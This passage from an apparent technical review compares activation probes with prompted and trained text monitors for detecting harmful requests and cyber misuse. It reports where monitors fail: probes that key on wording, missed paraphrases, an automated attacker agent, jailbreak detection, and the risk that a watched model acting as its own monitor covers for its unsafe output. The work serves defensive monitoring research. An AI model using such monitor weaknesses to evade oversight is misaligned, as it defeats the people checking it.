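| User's age | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 | Too little headroom to tell |
| User's gender | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 | Too little headroom to tell |

Gurnee and Tegmark's geography probes predicted the coordinates of a place from the activations at the end of its name. The table gives their results for Llama-2-70B. Garg's floor used only sequences of two to four characters in the name. Spelling accounts for about two-thirds of the world score, but the probe recovers most of what spelling misses. In New York City, names often include a borough or a number, and spelling does as well as the probe. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored only 0.22 there, below the floor. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form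 maps of a city, but a larger model could also be making better use of the names.

The same study also used probes to predict dates. The larger model's probe recovered 86% of the headroom for books, films and other entertainment, 58% for historical figures and 54% for news headlines.

Othello-GPT is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Placing a disc flips some of the opponent's discs, so a program has to simulate the flips to know the current board. Garg's floor ignored flips and used only who had placed each disc and when, yet it got 80% of the squares right, more than a linear probe for black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe for the same label got 89%, recovering 45% of the headroom above the floor. A linear probe for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move got 99%. So the model works out the flips, but how easily a linear probe can read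 the result depends on how the developer defines the label. A developer who had tried only the black, white or empty label might have concluded that the information wasn't there.

The results on truth are the most encouraging for monitoring. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on model activations to tell true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, a baseline that used only the wording did little better than chance, although it reached 97% to 99% on statements comparing two numbers. The stricter test was to train on one subject and test on another, where vocabulary from the first no longer helps. After training on number comparisons, the baseline was at chance on Spanish–English translations, while the probes were right 97% of the time.

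Other probes transferred poorly. A probe trained only on statements about cities scored 75% on negated versions of those statements with a 13-billion-parameter model and 37% with a 70-billion-parameter model. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7% and 55%, respectively, on "smaller than" statements. In both of the successful transfers in the table, the probe was trained on a set of statements together with its opposite. That may have kept it from learning a feature that goes with truth in one set and falsehood in the other.

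Chen and colleagues had reported probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. In Garg's test, a text classifier using word and character patterns scored 92% to 98%, and none of the probes did measurably better. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was full of cues. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by one model and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that it had partly learned the first model's style. Garg concludes only that these data can't show that the monitored model represents its user's attributes, not that it lacks such a representation. A developer who wanted these labels for this kind of text could get them from word counts.

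### Harmful requests and word patterns

Garg's four cases are about what models represent, and only indirectly about what a monitor could use. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes that detect harmful requests. They ran up to 500 prompts from each of several public datasets, some harmful and some harmless, through seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard simple classifier, on the last layer's activations at the final token.

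When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes' accuracy was above 98%. Wang and colleagues then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses no language model, on the same prompts. It counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in the harmful and in the harmless examples, and combines these frequencies as if the words occurred independently. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Because such a simple classifier does this well, a probe's high accuracy on these datasets is little evidence that it detects more than vocabulary and phrasing.

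The probes did much worse on new datasets. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, together with one of two harmful sets. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. They also wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, a new set of harmless prompts.

A badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 1% of AdvBench and none of HarmBench, so it was more likely to flag a harmless prompt than a harmful one. Its harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions, which consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe could do very well in training by distinguishing questions from instructions, and would then miss AdvBench's harmful instructions.

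Further experiments support an explanation of this kind:

- Cleaned prompts: GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in the prompts and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences.
- Paraphrased prompts: GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned sentences, so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the harmful datasets. The probes now correctly passed 83% to 100% of them.
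- Alarming words: the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

Wang and colleagues also compared layers in three of the models. Even at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, a probe reached 94% to 98% on familiar data. On AdvBench, first-layer probes caught 23% to 33% of the harmful requests, while probes at the middle and last layers caught 32% to 46%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the same failure at every layer. But the later-layer probes caught 8 to 18 percentage points more in every model, which may be a modest benefit of processing. It could also mean that those probes flag more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The comparison can't rule this out because it gives no false-positive rate for each layer.

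The models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when prompted to, even though the probes had failed to. The three smaller models tested correctly classified at least 96% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench and nearly all the harmless prompts.

Wang and colleagues' evidence is too limited to show that the problem is "inherent to the probing paradigm", as they claim. They base this partly on the fact that logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the cleaned prompts. But every probe learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset that differed in form as well as in content, and nothing in the training data indicated which difference mattered. They also used only the final token, which McKenzie and colleagues found to be a consistently poor choice for their own task. The naive Bayes scores come from familiar datasets, so we don't know whether a classifier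 based on word patterns would have failed as badly on new ones.

The experiments show that a common kind of evidence, high accuracy on a mixture of public datasets, doesn't show that a probe detects harm, even when the accuracy is 98%. A developer can guard against being misled by including harmless examples with the same phrasing and vocabulary as the harmful ones, by removing examples whose labels a word-count classifier can guess (as McKenzie and colleagues did), and by reporting that classifier's score on every test set, including the unfamiliar ones.

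### Learning from few labels

Activations could also help even where a text classifier would do just as well given enough examples. A developer may have only a few dozen examples of the behaviour to be detected, and a probe might learn more from them than a text classifier would. Pimentel and Cotterell compared fastText vectors with random ones and showed that two inputs can hold the same information but differ greatly in how fast a classifier learns from them.

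Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, measure how quickly a classifier learns from a representation. They plot the classifier's average loss on new data against the number of labelled examples it learned from. An ordinary test score is a single point on this curve. Mutual information depends on the loss the curve reaches with unlimited labels and a sufficiently flexible classifier, so it doesn't measure learning speed.

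They show with an example that the better input can change as labels accumulate. Each case is a string of d binary digits, and its label says whether the digits at certain hidden positions add up to an odd number. One classifier receives a noisy copy of the label that is right 90% of the time, so it reaches 90% accuracy almost at once and never improves. The other receives the raw digits. It can do little at first, but once it has seen d suitably different labelled cases, it can solve for the hidden positions and make no more mistakes. If d is 500, the classifier with the noisy copy is more accurate at 100 labels, but the one with the raw digits is more accurate at 1,000.

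The learning curves of a probe and a fine-tuned text classifier might cross in the same way. To account for such crossings, Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target loss, ε, and reporting how many labels each input needs to reach it, which they call the ε sample complexity. If neither input reaches the target with the labels available, it is too early to say which is better.

For monitors, a more useful version would plot recall at a fixed false-positive rate against the number of labelled harmful examples, with one curve for the activation monitor and one for the text monitor. Both should learn from the same examples, and the developer should repeat each training run with several random selections, because results from only 20 examples can depend on which ones were chosen. A prompted language model that has seen no examples would appear as a horizontal line, and the activation monitor's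 curve would cross it at the number of labels needed to match the prompted model. The count should include labels used to choose a layer, improve a prompt or set the threshold. Setting the threshold can require many labels, because a thousand harmless examples produce only ten false alerts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI plotted similar curves with AUROC instead of recall. Their four tasks were detecting harassment, detecting violence, recognising wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Experts had labelled the 2,610 passages for the harassment and violence tasks. The text monitor was the same GPT-4o model, instructed to answer yes or no, and its score was the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

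With enough labelled examples, plain probes could beat this text monitor, and their advantage was largest for wrong answers to factual questions. The text monitor didn't improve when Tillman and Mossing put between 1 and 32 labelled examples into its prompt, and it tended to get worse on harassment and violence. They suggest that the examples, often hundreds of tokens long, may have made the prompt too long for the model to handle well.

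### Asking a question before probing

The most label-efficient method in their study was prompted probing. They gave the model a passage followed by a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. With a plain probe, which has no added question, the last token's activations mostly serve to predict what comes next, and the relevant information may be scattered over earlier tokens. The question can't change the passage's activations because it comes later, but it can cause attention to bring information about violence to the last token, where the probe reads it.

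Prompted probes beat plain ones by the widest margin when there were few labeled examples. They also generalized better to unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test across single messages and longer conversations. Among probes that performed equally well on familiar data, prompted ones did at least as well as plain ones on unfamiliar data in all four comparisons. Adding the model's yes-or-no answer to the probe's score did not substantially improve on whichever of the two did better alone.

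With many labels, another method roughly matched prompted probing without asking the model a question. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of feature values, nearly all zero. Tillman and Mossing trained one on 136 billion tokens of unlabelled text and more briefly on chats. They then took each feature's highest value across the passage and trained a probe on the thousand most promising features. In two of the four tests on unfamiliar data, this method did worse than a plain probe.

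Prompted probing is weaker evidence for activation monitoring than plain probing. The model has to process the question, and sometimes the whole passage again, so the probe no longer reads activations that ordinary use already produced. This works much like a prompted text monitor with a trained classifier in place of a written answer. Plain probes are a better test of how readable the activations from ordinary use are, but they needed more labels. Tillman and Mossing also warn that if the watched model serves as the monitor, the question could signal it to cover for its own unsafe output. Plain probes avoid this risk because they don't add a question.

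Their study also leaves out the most important text monitor to compare against, a classifier fine-tuned on the same labels. They report informally that a much smaller fine-tuned model matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence, though it was trained on a different, larger dataset. They spent little effort on the wording of the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering, so the horizontal line is probably too low. Their harassment test set has 373 harmless passages, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about four false alarms, which is too few to estimate recall reliably at the thresholds a company would use.

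### Detectors that need no training

At the far left of the curve, where the developer has no labels, a prompted language model works, and part of the watched model itself might too. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons as detectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A neuron here is one unit in the small network inside each layer. It computes a number from the token's current activations, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to those activations. A neuron therefore resembles a probe whose weights came from the model's own training, and its number can serve as a score.

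The hard part is finding the right neuron among hundreds of thousands. Shone and Dunlap used the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, automatically written descriptions of it, and a tool for interpreting its output vector. An AI agent or a simple similarity search then chose the neuron. In open-weight models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the activations of single neurons already capture some of the distinctions a monitor needs, before a developer trains a probe. Training on labelled examples usually improves detection, and even without it, a developer needs some labels to set a threshold and check the result.

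Researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret single neurons because many respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that what a neuron adds to the output is more consistent than what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

For a monitor, though, what activates a neuron matters more than what the neuron outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B contributes the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has one clear meaning, but a developer who had seen only the password-cracking passages and used the neuron to detect password cracking would also get alerts about Bible study.

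## Which monitor detects more in a fair comparison?

Neither kind of monitor consistently detects more. When McKenzie and colleagues tested monitors on high-stakes conversations, the best text monitor beat the best activation probe. When Alfano and colleagues tested them on cyber misuse, a probe beat the best text monitor by 20 percentage points on one measure and by less than two on another. The two studies gave their monitors different amounts of labelled data and counted detections differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

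### What has to be equal

A comparison measures the value of activations only if the monitors are alike in other respects. Four matter most:

- Text: the text monitor should receive everything the watched model had processed by that point, including hidden instructions, reasoning and tool results.
- Labelled data: both monitors should learn from the same examples. A probe with thousands of labels and a text monitor with none differ in two ways at once.
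- False-positive rate: both should flag the same share of the same harmless cases, and a study should report the rate it observed in the test as well as the one it aimed for.
- Unit: both should score the same thing, either short passages or whole sessions.

Measuring recall per passage or per session can hide a large difference between monitors or create one. Suppose a harmful session has nine harmful passages and a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each one. It misses half the passages but only 0.2% of the sessions, because one alert is enough to catch a session. In practice, a monitor's misses tend to cluster in the same sessions, so it would miss more than 0.2% of sessions, but session recall is still usually higher than passage recall.

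A fair comparison also requires similar effort on both monitors. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompt templates for each text monitor and found that the choice of template could greatly change the result, especially for small models. If a developer spends weeks tuning a probe but only an afternoon writing the text monitor's prompt, the probe's lead may come from the extra tuning.

### Labels that come from reading the text

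In both studies, a language model assigned the labels by reading the text. If it always gives the same text the same label, the text X determines the label Y, so H(Y|X) = 0. A text monitor that repeated the labelling procedure exactly would then score 100%, and no activation monitor could do better. If the labelling model sometimes gives the same text different labels, that randomness is unrelated to the watched model's activations, so a probe can't predict it either.

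If a probe beats a text monitor on labels derived only from the text, such as those from people who read transcripts, the text monitor has failed to use something in the text. This is a practical advantage for the probe, but it can't show that activations hold information beyond the text. Testing for that requires labels from another source, such as a record of which of two versions of a model produced each session.

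A probe can also score higher by copying the labelling model's mistakes. Suppose the labelling model wrongly labels some penetration tests (attacks that a company commissions on its own systems) as harmful. A probe trained on those labels can learn to flag these sessions, and its flags count as correct because the same model labelled the test set. A text monitor that correctly judges the sessions harmless is marked wrong.

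*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a reference of this kind to evaluate a text monitor at Anthropic. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation and writes a brief verdict. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so if that classifier missed a harmful conversation, a correct flag would count as a false alarm.

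To check the language model's labels, McKenzie and colleagues had two people rate 20 conversations from each outside test set as high-stakes or low-stakes. The raters agreed with the model's label in 87% of cases and with each other in 78%. The labels are therefore about as good as one careful person's, but small differences between monitors may reflect how closely each matches the labelling model's biases more than how well it recognises high stakes.

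### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their monitors on about 8,000 synthetic messages. GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. One pair was a chemical plant illegally dumping waste near a coastal town and a school's composting project losing volunteers. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the messages in each pair as similar as it could in length and style.

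The roughly 6,500 test examples came instead from six existing datasets: chats with harmful requests, tool use by agents, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and attack prompts in several languages. GPT-4o labelled these too, and McKenzie and colleagues dropped the examples it found ambiguous, which made the test easier for every monitor. Half of the remaining examples were high-stakes.

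The attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse on the outside data, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. But prompting Llama-3.3-70B to monitor the text worked better than probing its activations. McKenzie and colleagues report the prompted model's average AUROC as 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another, both above the probe's 0.916.

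For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it is unclear which monitor did better. The probe scored 0.887, but the prompted model's score is 0.877 in one appendix and 0.916 in another.

The study's fairest test of activations against text compares the probe with fine-tuned classifiers, because both learned from the same synthetic messages. The probe beat the classifiers built on 1-billion-parameter models and on Gemma-3-12B, but the one built on Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that they tuned the Gemma model poorly. They couldn't fine-tune the two largest models for technical reasons, so the comparison lacks the strongest trained text monitor.

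The ranking also changes at low false-positive rates. At 1%, the best text monitor caught 55% of the high-stakes cases, against 43% for the best probe. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B was behind the probe in the main AUROC comparison but ahead of it at this rate. A developer who chose by AUROC alone would have picked the wrong monitor for a service that can tolerate few false alarms.

The averages also hide differences between datasets. On the multilingual attack prompts, the probe beat every text monitor except prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but on the mental-health posts it did worse than nearly all of them. It gave many false alarms there on very short messages with no context, such as "What's the schedule?"

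The probe overtook prompted Llama-3.3-70B after McKenzie and colleagues added labelled examples from the same sources as the test data. Even 32 examples helped. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same examples, so we don't know whether the classifiers would have improved as much.

### How Iris Cyber Probe works

The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Reflection AI's Beam model is called Iris Cyber Probe. For each token, it takes the vector of 5,120 numbers entering one of Beam's layers and compresses it to 64 features. A recurrent network then updates a running summary of 128 numbers:

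new summary = (1 − z) · old summary + z · candidate

The network computes the candidate and z from the current token's features. Each entry of z is between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the old summary to replace. The token's score is a weighted sum of the summary's entries, passed through a sigmoid. The score can therefore stay high throughout a harmful request and then fall if the model refuses.

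The 52,387 training conversations, about 2.1 billion tokens in total, came from real use, outside vendors and an automated attacker. The attacker is an AI agent that plays the user and tries to get a model to carry out a harmful task. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or alter the results of the model's tool calls.

A language model divided each conversation into passages, each covering a single request, action or explanation. It then labelled each passage by answering a fixed series of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy, using several calls per passage. It labelled 1,041,072 passages in total, 233,735 of them as harmful.

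During training, the loss for a passage was a weighted average over its tokens, with the largest weights on the tokens that scored highest. A few high-scoring tokens were enough to keep the loss low for a harmful passage. For a harmless passage, the probe had to give every token a low score, because a single high score would cause a false alarm.

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three prompted models: GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model received the conversation, including the reasoning and tool results, up to the end of a marked passage, so it had essentially the same text as the probe. Its instructions included the cyber policy as 42 detailed questions. Each model scored each passage from 0 to 100 in a single call, with little reasoning.

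### Passages and sessions

Iris Cyber Probe flagged 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, the best text monitor at this setting. But it also flagged 10.8% of the harmless passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. Both thresholds allowed alerts in at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, which doesn't determine the percentage of harmless passages flagged.

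We can estimate the probe's lead over Kimi K3 at equal false-positive rates. At a stricter setting, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful passages and flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. If a developer switched between the two settings at random, using the looser one 61% of the time, the probe would flag 7.2% of harmless passages, the same as Kimi K3, and catch 82% of harmful ones. So its lead is at least nine points, a little under half of the headline gap, and may well be larger, because a single well-chosen threshold usually does better than random switching.

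The stricter setting allows a more direct check because GLM-5.3 Flash and the probe happened to flag almost the same share of harmless passages, 1.57% and 1.59%. GLM caught 36.8% of the harmful passages and the probe caught 65.0%, so the probe's lead on passages is not an artefact of the threshold.

The probe's 10.8% false-alarm rate is also less of a nuisance than it sounds. About half of the harmless passages came from sessions that contained harm elsewhere. The probe flagged 21.0% of those, but only 0.8% of the passages in wholly harmless sessions, so roughly 96% of its false alarms on passages fell in sessions that deserved an alert anyway. Alfano and colleagues looked through these flagged passages and thought many were in fact harmful, which would mean the labelling model had missed them. Inspecting the text monitors' false alarms in the same way might have raised their scores too.

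The gap at the 5% setting nearly disappears for whole sessions. The probe flagged 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%, with false-positive rates of 5.4% and 5.9%. The standard errors are 0.6 and 0.9 points, so the difference could be chance. Harmful sessions had about nine harmful passages on average, so Kimi K3 could miss several and still catch the session. At this setting, a company that reviews a session after its first alert would see little difference in recall between the two monitors, but the difference would be large for a company that wants to block the harmful step and let the rest continue.

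At the 1% setting, the probe again had the highest session detection rate, at 80.2%, compared with 73.3% for GLM and 64.9% for Kimi K3. False-positive rates were between 1.0% and 1.3%.

Much of the text monitors' difficulty with passages was in detecting harm in the model's own work. At the 5% setting, Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of harmful requests but only 67.5% of harmful assistance, while the probe caught 94.7% and 92.4%. In one session, a user presented the destruction of a billing database as routine clean-up. The probe flagged both the request and the command that overwrote the data. Kimi K3 missed both, scoring the request 55 against a threshold of 63 and the command 50 against a threshold of 73.

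### Isolated requests

Alfano and colleagues also tested the monitors on CyberSecEval, a public benchmark from Meta. They used 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about security, each on its own rather than within a session. The probe had the highest AUROC of the four, 0.962, but all three text monitors did better at false-positive rates below 10%.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught more harmful requests than the probe when the two flagged similar numbers of harmless ones. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 74.8%, but the probe also flagged 43 of the 750 harmless requests, while DeepSeek flagged 17. At its stricter setting, the probe flagged 15 harmless requests and caught 67.6% of the harmful ones, about seven percentage points less than DeepSeek.

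The table below puts the three tests on one scale. Alfano and colleagues report partial AUROC up to a false-positive rate of 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. Undoing the rescaling gives the average recall over that range, which would be 5% for guessing. The table includes two simpler probes that Alfano and colleagues trained on the same labels. One scores each token separately with a small neural network, and the other uses attention pooling.

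| Monitor | Harmful passages | Harmful sessions | Isolated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 78% | 91% | 75% |
| Probe scoring each token separately | 69% | 88% | 75% |
| Attention probe | 59% | 87% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 54% | 83% | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 83% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 78% | 80% |

On isolated requests, the text monitors have a modest lead over the probe. The standard errors are about two points each, so the smallest differences may be chance, but the probe no longer has a clear lead in this test.

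On passages, the attention probe did only about as well as Kimi K3, even though the probe had activations and a million labels. The recurrent network scored 19 points higher than the attention probe with the same input and labels. So on passages, the probe's design appears to affect the result about as much as whether the monitor uses activations or text.

Training on labels for passages rather than whole sessions made an even bigger difference. When Alfano and colleagues trained the recurrent probe with one label per session instead, its rescaled partial AUROC on harmful requests within sessions fell from 0.900 to 0.641. On whole sessions it rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. The headline result measures detection within sessions, which is the same task that passage labels train a probe to do.

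In November 2026, Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI described another attention-based monitor in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*. According to Alfano and colleagues, it passes each token's activations through a small neural network, pools the outputs with attention and a decay, and learns from one label per conversation turn. Alfano and colleagues trained a related attention probe, but they used passage labels and combined the scores differently. Their probe's tie with Kimi K3 therefore doesn't show how OpenAI's monitor compares with a text monitor.

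### A million labels against a prompt

The biggest inequality in the Iris Cyber Probe study is in how the monitors used labelled data. The probe learned from about a million labelled passages, while the text monitors had a written policy and used labels only to set their thresholds. The comparison therefore favours the probe by an unknown amount.

Two results suggest that the amount is large. The probe's detection kept improving up to the full million passages, with no clear plateau. The source of the labels also mattered. The probe's rescaled partial AUROC on passages from real use and vendors was 0.698 when it was trained on about 325,000 passages from the automated attacker alone, and 0.836 when it was trained on slightly fewer passages drawn from all the sources.

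Text monitors also benefit from labels. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to answer with a single token whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack. This raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned before giving a verdict, even though the training had included no reasoning. On the related task of detecting dangerous actions that an AI agent takes without being asked, the same training gave 75% of the improvement that training on that task itself would have given.

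Training can make a text monitor less flexible. After learning to detect harm, the model sometimes kept judging harmfulness when Martin and Roger asked it a different question. For example, when they asked whether the user was French, it still answered yes if the request was harmful. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed this.

A fair test of Iris Cyber Probe would compare it with Kimi K3, or a smaller model, trained on the same million passages. So far, we know that a trained probe can beat a prompted text monitor at finding harmful passages, but not whether it would beat a trained text monitor.

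Cunningham, Peng and colleagues come closer to such a test in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which compares linear probes with dedicated text classifiers at detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). The probes did about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the watched model. Retraining the watched model's last layer as a detector worked better, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. These results suggest that a large trained text classifier would detect more jailbreaks than a linear probe, though it would take much more compute to run.

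### When harmful sessions are rare

These test sets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic does. In the Iris Cyber Probe test, 45% of the sessions were harmful. How useful a monitor's alerts are depends heavily on this share, known as the base rate. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are correct, called precision, is

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

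Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor has 94% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a million sessions, it would correctly flag 94 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 0.9% of its 10,093 alerts would be correct.

At the 5% setting, about 93% of the sessions that Iris Cyber Probe flagged in the test were harmful. If only one in 10,000 sessions were harmful, and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, fewer than 0.2% of the flagged sessions would be harmful.

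Small differences in the false-positive rate therefore matter more to reviewers than small differences in recall. If we take the session figures for the probe and Kimi K3 at face value, then in a million sessions the probe would catch one or two more harmful ones and raise about 4,100 fewer false alerts.

For half of the alerts to be correct at 94% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless session in 10,600. None of these test sets is large enough to measure such a low rate. Alfano and colleagues ran the monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and at the 5% setting the probe flagged 18 and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none. The comparison is rough because the text monitors scored each session as a whole and their thresholds were set separately. Even with no false alerts in this test, GLM's true rate could be as high as 0.12%, or about 1,200 false alerts in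 a million sessions.

Developers therefore often pass alerts to a second monitor, as OpenAI does with its model-based reviewer. In the example with 10,093 alerts, suppose the second monitor confirms 90% of the correct alerts and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 85 correct and 100 false alerts, so 46% of those remaining are correct. But a second monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging the same legitimate security work. If it confirms 20% of the false alerts, about 2,000 of them remain, and only 4% of the remaining alerts are correct.

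### Do the two monitors miss different cases?

Overall recall doesn't show whether using both monitors would catch more than the probe alone. At the 5% setting, Iris Cyber Probe missed 168 of the 2,828 harmful sessions and Kimi K3 missed about 209. If Kimi K3 missed all 168 of the sessions the probe missed, adding it would catch nothing more. If they had no misses in common, the two together would catch every harmful session.

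Counting the cases that only one monitor catches isn't enough to show that using both is better, because acting on an alert from either monitor also adds up their false alarms. For a fair comparison, the combination has to meet the same false-positive rate as each monitor alone.

Adding a probe can reduce the number of harmful sessions caught, even if the probe catches some that the text monitor misses. Suppose a developer can accept flagging 1% of harmless sessions, and a text monitor at that rate catches 800 of 1,000 harmful ones. To add a probe, the developer sets each monitor to flag 0.5% of harmless sessions, so that together they flag at most 1%. The text monitor now catches 760. If the probe catches 100 of the sessions that the text monitor misses, the total is 860, a gain of six percentage points. If it catches only 20 of them, the total is 780, fewer than the text monitor caught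 alone at 1%.

A better way to combine the monitors is to train a small classifier on their two scores:

combined score = a · text score + b · probe score

The developer fits a and b on one set of labelled sessions, sets the threshold on a second, and measures recall on a third. The probe's contribution is then

gain = recall(text and probe) − recall(text alone)

with both recalls at the same false-positive rate. This applies the idea of conditional probing to whole monitors.

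The test also needs a control, because averaging two monitors' scores reduces random error even if both monitors read the same input. The developer should measure the gain from adding a second text monitor that is about as accurate as the probe. Only a larger gain from the probe would suggest that activations provide something another text monitor wouldn't.

McKenzie and colleagues ran part of this test by averaging the scores of probes and text monitors. Several combinations had a higher average AUROC than either monitor alone, even some where the text monitor was weaker than the probe. They conclude that the two kinds of monitor make different errors. But adding the probe did not improve the best performance of prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest text monitor, and averaging with a prompted Gemma-3-1B made the probe much worse. They measured AUROC instead of recall at a fixed false-positive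 rate. The combinations they describe also all pair a probe with a text monitor, so some of the gain may come from averaging two scores rather than from combining two kinds of monitor.

Text monitors can also differ in which cases they miss. According to Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic, since June 2026 Claude's assessments of its own conversations have revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified. Claude writes these assessments in answer to a question about the conversation, so a developer who wants a monitor that misses different cases may not need to read activations.

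## How much does reading activations save?

A linear probe can need millions of times fewer operations than a text monitor, but a company saves far less than that. Serving software adds delays that aren't included in operation counts, someone has to label data and train the probe, and a text classifier that only has to match a linear probe can be small and cheap to run. Some text monitors can also reuse the monitored model's computation, which removes most of the remaining difference.

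### Counting operations

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying activations by weights. Each weight the model uses for a token requires one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 2P operations, where P is the number of weights used. Many current models use only some of their weights, called active parameters, for each token. Beam, the model that Alfano and colleagues monitored, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token.

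A text monitor with 30 billion active parameters therefore needs

2 × 30,000,000,000 = 60 billion operations per token.

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation vector. Beam's vectors have 5,120 entries, so the probe needs

2 × 5,120 = 10,240 operations per token.

The text monitor needs about 5.9 million times as much computation as the probe. Kramár and colleagues point out that the watched model has already computed the vector the probe reads, so the only extra computation is running the probe. McKenzie and colleagues also estimate a saving of about six orders of magnitude.

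The 350,000-parameter Iris Cyber Probe uses 5,120 × 64 weights to compress each vector, 2 × 64 × 128 to update its running summary and 128 to compute the score. That makes 344,192 multiplications per token, or 688,384 operations counting additions. The 30-billion-parameter text monitor still needs about 87,000 times as many operations.

Compressing the vector takes 95% of the probe's operations, so the recurrent network that follows adds little computation. The attention probe in the same study uses only 5% fewer operations, and it found far fewer harmful passages. A probe that compares every token with all the earlier ones can require much more computation, because the work grows with the square of the session's length. Alfano and colleagues tested one such design. On a session of 41,000 tokens, the average in their test set, it uses about 32 times as many operations as Iris Cyber Probe,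 and it detected slightly less.

For that average session, Iris Cyber Probe needs about 28 billion operations in total. GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller of the two text monitors that did best in the study, has 18 billion active parameters and needs 36 billion operations for a single token.

### Processing the same text again

These counts assume that a monitor processes each token once. A text monitor that checks a session after every step may process the early tokens many times. If a session has T tokens and the monitor makes n evenly spaced checks, starting from the beginning each time, it processes

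T/n + 2T/n + … + T = T(n + 1)/2 tokens.

For 20,000 tokens and 19 checks, that is 200,000 tokens, or ten times the length of the session.

A prefix cache avoids most of this. For each token, every attention layer computes a key and a value, two vectors that later tokens use to retrieve information from it. Since information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, adding text at the end doesn't change the keys and values already computed. Serving software can store them and process only the new text. In the Iris Cyber Probe study, caches supplied 86% of the input for Kimi K3 and 83% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Alfano and colleagues assumed 85% for all three text monitors when they estimated costs. At that rate, the example still has 30,000 tokens to process, 1.5 times the length of the session.

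Each model needs its own cache, because keys and values depend on the model's weights. A separate text monitor can't use the watched model's cache, so it has to process every token of the session at least once. The monitor with 30 billion active parameters performs 60 billion operations per token, compared with Beam's 46 billion. Running it on all of Beam's traffic would more than double the total number of operations.

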